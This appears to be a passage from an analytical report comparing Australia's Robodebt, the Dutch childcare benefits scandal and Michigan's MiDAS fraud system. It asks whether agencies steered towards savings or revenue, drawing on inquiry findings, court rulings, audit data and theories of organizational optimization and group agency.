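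According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Social Services had told Human Services by late January 2015 that the plan needed new legislation. Social Services also considered the A$1.2 billion figure unrealistic and recommended a lower one. One reason was the risk of false positives, including people who had earned their money while off benefits. The same problem later produced Deanna Amato's false debt.

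Withnell told Golightly that the department could still do the reviews under its existing arrangements, at a higher cost. Golightly replied that they might keep this "up our sleeve" as a contingency. So at this stage officials had at least two options in mind. They could ask Parliament to allow averaging, or they could investigate cases properly and save less money.

Morrison signed the brief on 20 February. It still forecast A$1.2 billion in savings and included Social Services' advice that legislation would be needed. A few days later, Golightly told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Wilson answered that the government needed legislation to change how it calculated income.

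On 27 February Withnell met two Social Services officials and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had his staff delete the sentence explaining that the system would distribute income equally over the period of employment. In its place they wrote that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". They also recorded on the checklist that the proposal required no legislation.

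The proposal still included 866,857 reviews, and the costings still depended on averaging the income of everyone who did not reply. If Withnell had actually replaced averaging with proper investigations, the department would have needed far more staff and the expected savings would have fallen sharply. He changed the description of the method without changing the projected results. This is much better evidence that savings mattered to the department than the size of the forecast.

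Social Services tried again in early March, asking Human Services to state that the proposal would need legislation. Scott Britton, who ran the compliance branch, acknowledged the message, but nobody added the warning. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

Human Services also had an early estimate of averaging's effect. In late 2014 its staff applied the method to a sample of old cases and found an apparent overpayment in 94 per cent of them. Another planning document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. Yet the department later told the Ombudsman that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. Both statements could be true, because a rise in the total doesn't show how many debts were wrong in each direction. But at least some officials had been told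 before the launch that the method increased debts overall.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

In January 2017, after weeks of news reports about false debts, the Ombudsman began to investigate. The inquiry threatened the scheme more directly than the complaints had, because the Ombudsman could have found averaging unlawful.

Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who said that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" when a person failed to provide information. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, the advice cited no legislation or case supporting this. The Royal Commission found that officials had pressured the lawyer.

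On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice about averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an official circulated a draft reply at 11 a.m. on 23 February that mentioned both the 2014 and the 2017 advice. The reply the department sent at 4:21 p.m. included only the 2017 advice, which was favourable. Wilson at first said she could not remember removing the 2014 advice, but later conceded that she probably had.

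The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically about advice on changing the law. This time Social Services handed over the 2014 advice, but said Human Services had since dealt with the concerns it raised by letting people correct the tax office's figures. This was false, because the plan had included that opportunity from the beginning. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

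This concealment is harder to attribute to a pursuit of savings. Social Services had opposed averaging in 2014, and by 2017 Wilson had her own reasons to avoid questions about how her department had allowed it to go ahead. Fear of exposure explains the missing advice at least as well as concern for the budget does. It doesn't fit the rewriting of the Cabinet proposal as well, because in February 2015 there was no failed scheme to cover up.

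Ministers also defended Robodebt in public. The Royal Commission accused Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services in 2017, of a "reprehensible" media strategy, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. Commissioner Holmes found that he had used the media to counter-attack against critics even though he knew about the scheme's failures and the harm it did to people.

### Two inquiries and the question of intent

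The Royal Commission investigated the whole scheme and reported in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had to decide only whether each person's conduct was corrupt, a legal category that includes acting dishonestly in public office. The Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate, but later heard more than 40 witnesses and published its report in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services.

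The two inquiries agree about much of what happened but differ on what people intended.

| | Royal Commission (2023) | Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Withnell | Deliberately misled Cabinet's committee | Deliberately misled Social Services, but perhaps not the committee |
| Wilson | Deliberately misled the Ombudsman | The same, though not at the first meeting |
| Campbell | Knowingly involved in misleading the committee | No corrupt conduct |
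| Morrison | Understood that the plan used averaging and failed to ask obvious questions | Reasonably relied on his officials; no corrupt conduct |

The disagreement over Withnell depends on whether he believed the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped, since the number of reviews and the savings had hardly changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that Withnell knew averaging was still central. But it thought his colleagues might have persuaded him that averaging needed no new law. In that case, he would have lied to Social Services without meaning to deceive Cabinet about the law.

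The second inquiry attributed Withnell's conduct to pressure and exhaustion rather than a plot to take money from poor people. Witnesses described Golightly as a frightening manager who bullied her staff and would not accept failure. The Commission thought it likely that she told Withnell about Wilson's objection and demanded that he do something about it. It concluded that he was exhausted and gave up "insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life".

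This explanation makes Withnell's own wishes less important, but it still supports the idea that the department was steering towards a result. An exhausted manager who wants a quiet life will do whatever satisfies the person above him. If keeping a budget measure's savings intact satisfied Golightly, then Withnell's conduct served that result whether or not he cared about it.

The Commission accepted Morrison's evidence that he had not asked anyone to remove the legal obstacle, and no official who testified had heard him do so. The Commission suggested that Golightly got the idea from a general belief among senior officials that the government wanted to avoid risky votes in the Senate. It may also have come from Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, who asked in her notes of a meeting with Golightly what they could do without having to legislate. If so, officials were responding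 to what they thought ministers wanted, without an order.

Morrison had signed a brief that mentioned the need for legislation, and a month later he presented a proposal stating that none was needed. When Holmes asked why he had not inquired further, he said, "That is how the cabinet process works." The second inquiry found this believable because ministers considered many proposals in long meetings and relied on short summaries. This is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty but a less convincing defence of his competence, and the Commission stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption.

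Near the end of its report, the Commission quotes Justice Murphy, who approved the original class action settlement in 2021, on preferring to explain events by a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Murphy wrote this before the Royal Commission had uncovered the evidence behind the two findings of corruption. There are also other possible explanations. A department can persistently pursue a target even when most of the people doing the work are frightened, hurried or mistaken, and only a few lies are told at the points where the plan would otherwise have stopped.

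The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. The lack of a prosecution is therefore not evidence that the Commission doubted its findings.

### Workload, silence and honest mistakes

The officials also had reasons other than savings. The plan began partly as a solution to a backlog. After a meeting in October 2014, Britton wrote that the two departments had discussed the many matches they created "with no capacity to complete". Human Services also wanted to clear old discrepancies before a new system required employers to report wages as they paid them. It said in its proposals that employers would have less paperwork, and digital letters were part of a wider move to put government services online.

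These motives are reasonable and explain the automation quite well, but they explain less well why the department kept averaging after the legal warning. If officials had mainly wanted to clear a backlog, they could have closed the older cases or reviewed only the largest discrepancies. Instead, the government extended the scheme to five more financial years in the mid-year budget updates of 2015 and 2016. Workload and savings were closely connected, though, because automation made each review cheap and cheap reviews produced the savings forecast.

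Poor communication between the departments also did a lot of damage. One Social Services official later said that the plan had seemed laughable, and another that it was so bad it made them want to swear, but neither told Human Services. Social Services received its legal advice just before Christmas and didn't pass it on until the new year. One warning in March took three days to reach Jason Ryman, the Human Services director working on the proposal, because a colleague delayed forwarding it for unexplained reasons, and another apparently never reached him.

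Some officials at Human Services also sincerely thought that averaging was legal. Officers had long used it as a last resort after a full investigation, and Ryman and Britton saw no difference in principle between that and using it when a person had failed to reply. They may have misread other advice, which said that the government needed no new law to spend money on the measure but did not address how it could calculate debts.

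The National Anti-Corruption Commission put much of the blame on the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, but ignorance can be convenient. In January 2015 Ryman asked the department's lawyers whether the system could apply the tax office's data automatically when someone didn't respond. The lawyers answered his questions, but nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful, and their advice didn't discuss it. That may have been an oversight, though it is a much stranger one given that Social Services had already raised the issue directly.

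Withnell knew what the plan involved, so neither silence nor honest error can explain what he said on 27 February. But together they explain some of the rest of Robodebt, so less of it has to be attributed to deliberate action. The department may have pursued savings at a few decisive moments and, for most of the time in between, carried on without a deliberate aim.

### Forecasts or money?

If Human Services was trying to maximize the money it recovered, it did badly. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the government spent A$971 million on running, suspending and winding back the scheme. After savings, the net cost was about A$565 million, which implies savings of around A$406 million, less than a tenth of the A$4.77 billion goal.

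These figures don't prove that the department was indifferent to money in 2015, because they include the costs of ending an unlawful scheme, which officials couldn't have known then. The department had collected about A$751 million on the unlawful debts before the government had to repay it, and the accounts would have looked far better without the legal defeat.

Even so, the department's behaviour makes more sense if its target was forecast savings. A forecast benefits a government as soon as it publishes a budget, because ministers can use the expected money to reduce a deficit or pay for something else. Any shortfall would have to be dealt with in a later year. In the May 2015 Budget, the government said the savings from the package would go towards budget repair and other priorities, although the online system was still more than a year from its launch.

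Human Services' handling of the forecast also fits this explanation. Social Services warned that A$1.2 billion was at the upper end of what was possible, but Human Services left the figure in the brief. Officials who wanted to know how much money they would recover should have welcomed the warning. Human Services also began the full scheme without properly evaluating the pilots, which could have shown how many of the expected debts were real.

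The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that departments write down the assumptions behind such savings and give them to the Department of Finance to test. According to its abstract, the commission's report also discusses the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings.

Forecast savings were a proxy for money recovered, which was a proxy for correct payments. Other people had their own proxies. Harfield's superiors wanted a certain number of reviews, the contractors described quotas for closed cases, and Probe Group earned a share of what people paid. A false debt did not lower any of these measures, at least until someone challenged it.

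### Testing the department

Whether the department passes the disturbance test depends on which outcome it is assumed to have been pursuing. It fails if the outcome was correct payments, and the evidence is mixed if the outcome was actual savings. If the outcome was keeping a large savings measure in the budget, the department did well for several years. The measure stayed there despite the legal advice of 2014, Social Services' objections in 2015, the complaints of 2016 and the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017.

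Officials responded to different obstacles in different ways, while the reviews and expected savings stayed much the same. They reworded a proposal when lawyers objected to the method, and removed a document when an investigator asked for legal advice. These responses are better evidence that the department was pursuing savings than the rule's survival alone, which could have been due to inertia.

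Attempts to correct the scheme itself are a harder test than a payslip or a missed letter. Officials resisted several of these attempts, but their resistance had limits. Renee Leon, who succeeded Campbell as secretary of Human Services, raised concerns about the scheme's legality in 2018. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts soon afterwards. According to the Royal Commission, Leon was the first person to take steps to end the scheme, whereas a relentless optimizer of savings might have searched for another justification.

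The adaptation test is whether the department would have acted differently if its actions had had different consequences. For years it had left most discrepancies alone because checking them took too much staff time. Campbell told a Senate committee in June 2015 that, with the new approach, the savings "now far outweigh the cost", according to the website eigenmagic. The department began pursuing these cases when automation made them look profitable, which is some evidence that profitability was the reason.

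There are also signs that the department was prepared to look for savings elsewhere when its target was at risk. According to leaked documents mentioned by YourLifeChoices, the department could not achieve its estimated savings without including a "sensitive" group of people. The documents also suggest that pensioners might be next. The averaging software could not have looked for savings elsewhere, because it had no way to make up for even one lost debt. However, a leaked plan does not prove that the department carried it out.

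The department was less responsive to harm, but it did respond. Its staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the original letters, because forcing people to reply online was vital to the savings. The pause in early 2017 and the changes that followed, including adding a telephone number to the letters, probably cost the department money. A body that cared only about savings would have avoided them unless it thought they were necessary to keep the scheme. The department did not give up averaging, on which most of the savings depended, until after the Solicitor-General's advice.

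## Did the Dutch and Michigan agencies follow the same pattern?

The Dutch and Michigan agencies followed the same pattern only in part. The Dutch tax authority worked under a rule that fraud control should pay for itself, much as Australian officials had a savings forecast to protect. Michigan's unemployment agency collected far more penalty money after it automated its fraud findings. But there is little evidence that anyone had set it a revenue target, and it switched the automation off while penalty revenue was still rising.

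### Losing the whole benefit

Two Dutch parliamentary inquiries examined the childcare benefits scandal. The first published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The second, on fraud policy more generally, published *Blind to People and the Law* in February 2024. Both blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges more than software.

The benefit covered part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents paid the rest. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents have receipts for only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Under a proportional rule, €11,500 of the costs would count and the benefit would fall to €9,583, so the family would owe €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule,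 they would owe €10,000, or 24 times as much.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. It then ruled that the authority could have reduced benefits proportionally all along.

The authority also investigated families in groups. In 2013, after a scandal over benefits claimed fraudulently in the names of Bulgarian citizens, it set up a team to pursue childminding agencies it suspected of organizing fraud. The team treated the agencies' clients as suspects too. In the best-known case, the authority stopped payments to roughly 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven before asking for their paperwork.

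Officials assumed that about 80 per cent of the people in such a group were guilty. Even if they had been right, stopping payments to 300 families would have harmed 60 innocent ones. If only 20 per cent were guilty, it would have harmed 240. The investigations were a poor test of which figure was right, because a family with one missing receipt looked like another confirmed case.

The "business case" for this work required the extra spending on fraud control to pay for itself through the money it recovered. The all-or-nothing rule made that much easier, since €500 in missing receipts could bring in €10,000. But the rule was older than the business case, so the need for revenue doesn't explain why the rule existed. At most, that need helps explain why officials were slow to give the rule up.

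The harm can't be split into percentages between these rules and the risk model, because a family had to be both selected and billed, but it is possible to consider what would have happened if only one had changed. If officials had replaced only the model, using a lottery instead, different families would have received equally ruinous bills. If they had kept the model and made the recovery rule proportional, the family in the example would have received a bill for €417. The group investigations started with suspicion of a childminding agency, so they could reach a family regardless of its risk score. The rules therefore explain most of the financial damage, while the model helps to explain who suffered it, and using nationality to choose those families was a separate wrong.

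### MiDAS, step by step

MiDAS had no trained model. It was a US$47 million rule-based system that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how it turned a discrepancy into a fraud penalty:

1. The software compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided them by 13 and treated the result as each week's pay. It flagged anyone who appeared to have earned wages while on benefits. Staff could also open a case when a former employer disputed a claim.
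2. The software sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. It mailed this to the last known address or posted it to an online account, with an email that did not mention fraud. Some of the claims were six years old.
3. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they didn't, the software found that they had deliberately misled the agency. It reached the same finding if they chose "I needed the money" or said that someone else had reported or filed for them, even if they denied any intent to deceive.
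4. The software demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, or usually twice the amount if it was under US$500. Interest ran at 1 per cent a month.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

The first step averages income over a quarter instead of a year, and it produces the same kind of error as Robodebt. Suppose Person G earns US$1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and correctly receives US$300 a week in benefits for the other seven. The software divides US$7,800 by 13 and gets US$600 a week. If nobody earning that much can receive benefits, all US$2,100 of G's benefits appear to be an overpayment. Adding the fourfold penalty brings the bill to US$10,500. With Robodebt's ten per cent surcharge instead, the bill would be US$2,310.

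The agency notified Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, that she had earned exactly US$733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded that she repay US$4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$18,824. Cole said she had never received the questionnaires, although someone had often logged into her account. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case shows how the method worked but is weaker evidence that the agency made a mistake.

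Other errors came from lost or unreadable records rather than averaging. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, describes how the agency lost or corrupted records when it moved them from its old computer. MiDAS also couldn't read documents that staff had scanned into another system. One man faxed in his form, and the agency still accused him of fraud because the information never reached the software.

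MiDAS fails the search test for the same reason Robodebt's averaging rule does. It followed a fixed path for each answer and never compared the paths by how much money they would bring in. It treated three of the questionnaire's eight possible explanations as fraud, while software that maximized penalties would have treated all eight that way.

### How many findings were wrong?

The most often quoted error rate, 93 per cent, comes from the agency's own first review of more than 22,000 findings made by the computer. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state auditor found that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings appealed to them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 per cent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure doesn't establish the error rate for everyone.

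Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers the people who did not appeal.

| Fraud findings examined | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Appealed findings, in the state auditor's report | 92% |
| More than 22,000 computer findings, in the agency's first review | 93% |
| 40,195 unappealed computer findings, in the full review | 85% |
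| 22,589 unappealed findings with staff involvement, in the full review | 44% |

The last two rows show half the error rate where humans were involved, but their involvement may not be the cause. The computer had referred those cases to investigators for a reason, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff could also use the same decision trees as the software, which left little room for judgement. The boundary between the groups is uncertain, because the agency had earlier estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its findings might have been fully automated.

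Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud had still been overpaid. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Even so, an honest mistake led to a much smaller bill than fraud, because only fraud carried the penalty.

Averaging mattered most in the cases involving staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaging led to 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals in one batch. The federal government had by then forbidden the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many did not. Some people whose findings were reversed may have worked while claiming benefits.

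### The penalty fund

Repaid benefits went back to the fund that had paid them, while penalties and interest went into a separate state account. In *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, Gielczyk (2019) traced the account's growth for the Michigan legislature. MiDAS started in October 2013, on the first day of the 2013–14 fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Revenue (US$ million) | Spending (US$ million) | Closing balance (US$ million) |
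|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017–18 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, attributes most of the account's growth up to 2016 to money wrongly collected from workers. Gielczyk says nobody knows how much came from those workers. The account also received penalties from employers, and its revenue had roughly doubled in the three years before MiDAS. The balance grew so quickly partly because the state spent almost nothing from it.

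That low spending weakens the claim that the agency built MiDAS to fund itself. Under Michigan Legislature's *MCL 421.10*, the money could pay for running the unemployment system, but federal funds covered most of those costs, and the agency left the penalty money largely untouched while automated fraud findings were at their peak. In 2015, legislators responded to the growing revenue by allowing the state to spend it on job training, among other things. Australian ministers, by contrast, had counted the expected savings in the budget before the online system existed.

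There is better evidence that someone wanted more fraud findings. CSG, the contractor that managed the project, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff had thought such findings were too harsh on claimants. CSG could have wanted to overcome that reluctance without considering revenue, but each time the software classified an honest mistake as fraud, the penalty account could receive up to four times the overpayment.

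### Warnings in Michigan

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the decision trees to find fraud, but the agency's leaders did not listen. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited his testimony in its 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It is unclear whether he told Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or her predecessor.

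That same month, a judge dismissed a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The man had correctly reported quitting his job, and the agency had already denied him benefits for it. Similar decisions followed. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a hearing, and claimants had sued in federal court.

Moffett-Massey turned off automated fraud findings in August 2015. She said staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor then warned her that a computer was not allowed to make these decisions, and she replied that her agency had found no such restriction in the regulations. In November the department formally found that the agency had violated federal law.

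Michigan's managers were stubborn in a different way from the Australian officials. They ignored warnings for more than a year, which inertia or poor management could explain. They then gave up automatic findings but defended having used them, whereas the Australian officials reworded their plan so that averaging could continue. If Michigan's agency had been steering towards penalties, we would expect it to have looked for another way to collect them after August 2015. Revenue did rise for another year, but the agency was still collecting old debts. Revenue then fell by almost half, though Gielczyk is unsure why.

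The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that bound the agency not to make automated fraud findings. The agency reviewed its old cases and began refunding more than US$20.8 million. It overturned every finding based on a failure to answer the questionnaire.

### Bauserman and Cahoo

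Refunds did not compensate people for what happened while the agency held their money. Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant in the main state lawsuit, received a bill for US$19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it declared its findings void and returned the money.

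The court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay US$20 million that October. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024.

Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* reports that more than 3,000 people are sharing the settlement, which works out to less than US$6,700 each on average, before any legal costs. The agency had reversed roughly 44,000 unappealed findings, although one person could have several. Many people missed out because the court had ruled in 2019 that only claims filed within six months of a person first losing property would count. State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment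 Fraud* (2022) confirms that this ruling reduced the number who could be paid.

Cahoo, the federal case against agency staff and contractors, achieved less. In 2020 the district court found strong evidence that MiDAS had failed to meet basic standards of due process, but would not let the claimants sue as a group because their experiences differed too much. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. It held that no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional, and did not decide whether they were. Claims against two contractors were still pending then. Neither lawsuit depended on why the agency had designed the system this way, so the outcomes are little help in judging its motives.

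### The three cases compared

| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of software | Written rules | Trained risk model, alongside group investigations by staff | Written rules |
| Who gained from each flag | A department and ministers with a savings forecast | A fraud programme that had to pay for itself | A state penalty account, later used for job training |
| Response to warnings | Officials reworded the plan and withheld legal advice | Managers set a legal memo aside | Managers ignored early warnings, then turned off automated findings |
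| What stopped it | A test case and the Solicitor-General's advice | Pressure from parents, journalists and legislators, then a change in case law | The director, after staff complaints and during a lawsuit |

The closest parallel to the Australian legal advice is a Dutch memo from March 2017, in which Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards the families in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. Because the fraud programme had to cover its costs, the authority had a financial reason to avoid paying compensation, but managers who feared admitting a mistake would have behaved the same way.

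The Dutch and Australian cases are somewhat alike in the role money played, but all three agencies also treated missing evidence as evidence against the person. Australians who did not reply were given a debt based on their averaged income, Dutch parents with incomplete receipts lost the entire benefit, and Michigan claimants who did not answer were labelled fraudsters. Michigan could then charge five times the supposed overpayment, and the Dutch family in the example owed 24 times what it would have owed under a proportional rule.

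### Similar software without a revenue target

A revenue target was probably not necessary for serious harm, and it certainly wasn't sufficient. Michigan is a reasonable test because its system averaged wages and penalized people for not responding, as Robodebt did, but had no known savings target. It still did a lot of damage. Amsterdam expected its Smart Check system to save money, but abandoned it after a disappointing pilot.

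Australia's own history supports the revenue explanation better, because the department handled the same kinds of records far more carefully before it had a large savings forecast to meet. However, it automated the reviews at about the same time, so the low cost of automation may explain the change as much as the forecast does.

More plausibly, targets affect how long a bad system lasts. Michigan's automated findings ran for 22 months, while the Australian and Dutch practices lasted for years. But three cases are far too few to establish this, and Michigan also had a federal regulator that could overrule it.

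### Choosing cases because they went wrong

These cases are famous because they were disasters, which makes them a poor sample for finding out what causes disasters. Suppose that 90 per cent of all welfare fraud systems have a savings forecast and that the forecasts make no difference to the harm. The chance that three randomly chosen scandals would all involve one is still 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The useful comparison is between

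P(scandal | savings target) and P(scandal | no savings target)

and estimating either requires counting the systems that caused no scandal.

Larger collections of cases don't solve the problem. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 systems, 24 of which had been abandoned. It includes only systems that organizations had already dropped or that critics wanted them to drop, and only those with enough public information to reconstruct events. The 43 cases in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* come partly from that collection, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

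*Beyond Explanation* examines 168 legal disputes, so it leaves out harm that nobody challenged. It also warns that its results cannot establish what causes a challenge to succeed. Opacity was the main obstacle in only 7 per cent of the cases, but people who don't know why a system rejected them may never go to court.

Some of the apparent difference between the Australian and Michigan agencies may also come from how hard investigators looked for a motive. Australian investigators could compel officials to testify and compare successive drafts of a Cabinet proposal. Without those drafts, the department's conduct in early 2015 might have looked like Michigan's, a bad rule that managers were slow to fix. A fairer test would cover every American state that checks unemployment claims against employers' wage reports, including states that have never made the news, and examine whether reversals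 of fraud findings are related to who keeps the penalties.

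## Can an agency and its software be one optimizer?

Robodebt's averaging rule had no goal, and the officials who seem to have pursued forecast savings did not calculate the debts themselves. Some writers therefore think it is a mistake to separate the software from the institution when assigning blame. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in a case study of Robodebt, argue that nobody can understand such large systems without considering the organizations and policies around them. A forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, counts an organization's computers as part of the organization and credits the whole with a lot of optimization power. It also reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, thought organizations were not versatile enough to count as intelligences.

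Anyone who argues that an agency and its software form one optimizer has to explain how the officials and the software together steer outcomes. Belonging to the same department is not enough, since the office furniture belongs to it too.

### Choosing a rule by its savings

Suppose officials write eight drafts of a debt-raising rule, forecast the savings from each, and adopt the draft with the highest forecast. By Yudkowsky's measure, that choice amounts to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of optimization. The chosen rule may be a single division, which compares no alternatives when it runs and has no objective of its own. But the computer runs this rule rather than one of the other seven because the officials preferred savings. Their selection fitted the rule to their objective, much as a training procedure fits a fraud classifier to an objective.

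Choosing the draft with the highest forecast savings can also favour bad rules, even if every official involved would prefer accurate ones. If all eight drafts would really save A$500 million, and each forecast has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of A$100 million, the highest forecast will be about A$142 million too high on average, because it usually belongs to a draft whose error happened to be upwards. If the forecasts count false debts as savings, a rule that raises false debts has an upward error built in, so it will tend to be chosen over an accurate rule.

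The Australian record shows much less selection than this. Officials discussed two options in early 2015, and picking the better one counts as one bit, because a random choice would pick it half the time. Bits also don't measure the stakes, so picking the best of eight drafts counts as three bits whether the drafts differ by a dollar or a billion dollars.

If the agency chooses the rule only once, the rule is just a product of optimization. The agency and the rule start to look like one optimizer only if the agency keeps adjusting the rule in response to the rule's results, as with the engineer and the thermostat.

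### The agency's control loop

Chin and colleagues distinguish between an entity, which sets goals, and a system, which is whatever the entity uses to achieve them. A thermostat is only a system, because somebody else chooses the temperature. A corporation can be an entity because it behaves as if it wants profit, whether or not it experiences anything. One body can also be both. In the Apollo programme, the US government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers.

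On this account, the department was an entity and Robodebt's software was part of its system, so the whole could have a goal even if the software had none. To achieve its goals reliably, the system needs a control loop that repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes, and the sensing has to include what the last intervention changed.

Robodebt's software did each of these things, but its results hardly affected what it did next. It read the tax records, calculated a debt and sent a notice. It recorded whether people replied, but not whether its debts were correct. Managers closed the feedback loop by counting reviews and savings, comparing them with the budget and adjusting the process. They did this more slowly than the software acted on recipients.

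The managers' choice of measures limited what the agency and its software could steer towards together. If the managers had tracked the share of debts that proved correct when checked against payslips, and acted on it, the agency and the same software would have steered towards accuracy. The managers would probably have turned averaging off within months.

The sensing was also too coarse. Chin and colleagues list insufficient granularity among the ways sensing can fail, and a yearly income total is a clear example when the benefit depends on income in each fortnight. An agency can still pursue a number it measures well, such as completed reviews, while measuring people's incomes badly.

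Many things count as entities under this framework, though. Chin and colleagues say that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody set it that goal, and they concede that attributing such goals is rather subjective. So an agency's response to obstacles is stronger evidence that it optimizes than its status as an entity.

### Decisions that belong to a group

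The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter test in *Group Agency* (2011), where "agency" means the ability to act for goals, not a government body. An agent must represent how things are, have some motivation about how they should be, and be able to act on both. A small robot that looks for fallen cylinders on a table and stands them up counts as an agent. A group can also count if its organization gives it views and aims that it keeps reasonably consistent.

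Such a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three officials should approve a scheme only if it is both lawful and will save money.

| | Is it lawful? | Will it save money? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the scheme, they reject it two to one. If they vote on each of the two conditions and let the results decide, they approve it, although only one of them is in favour. So knowing what each official thinks of the scheme isn't enough to work out the group's decision without also knowing the voting procedure.

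Software can be part of that procedure. When people did not respond, Robodebt used their averaged income. This rule decided cases that no official had considered, and it might have decided many of them in ways that any official who reviewed them would have rejected. Like a voting rule, it did this without having desires.

The Australian government was probably not a group agent in this sense, because Human Services misled Social Services about averaging and the two departments held opposite views of the law. Human Services alone is a better candidate, since its conduct was at least consistent.

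### Bureaucracies run by system designers

Software had become part of the decision procedure in some Dutch government bodies long before the childcare scandal. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, give the example of student grants. Officials once judged each student personally, sometimes on strange grounds. They decided that one girl should get less than a boy would because she could sew her own clothes.

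Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the decision the software generated. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, there are no caseworkers, and the key employees are the software designers.

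The same thing happened with speeding fines. A prosecutor had once been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new system did not allow this. At first the collection agency did not even print its telephone number on the penalty notices, and the original Robodebt letters also lacked one.

Discretion in such a bureaucracy moves to the designers, who decide what a vague legal term means in code, and their reading then applies to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis mention a small forerunner of averaging, a formula for students' travel expenses that a court refused to accept.

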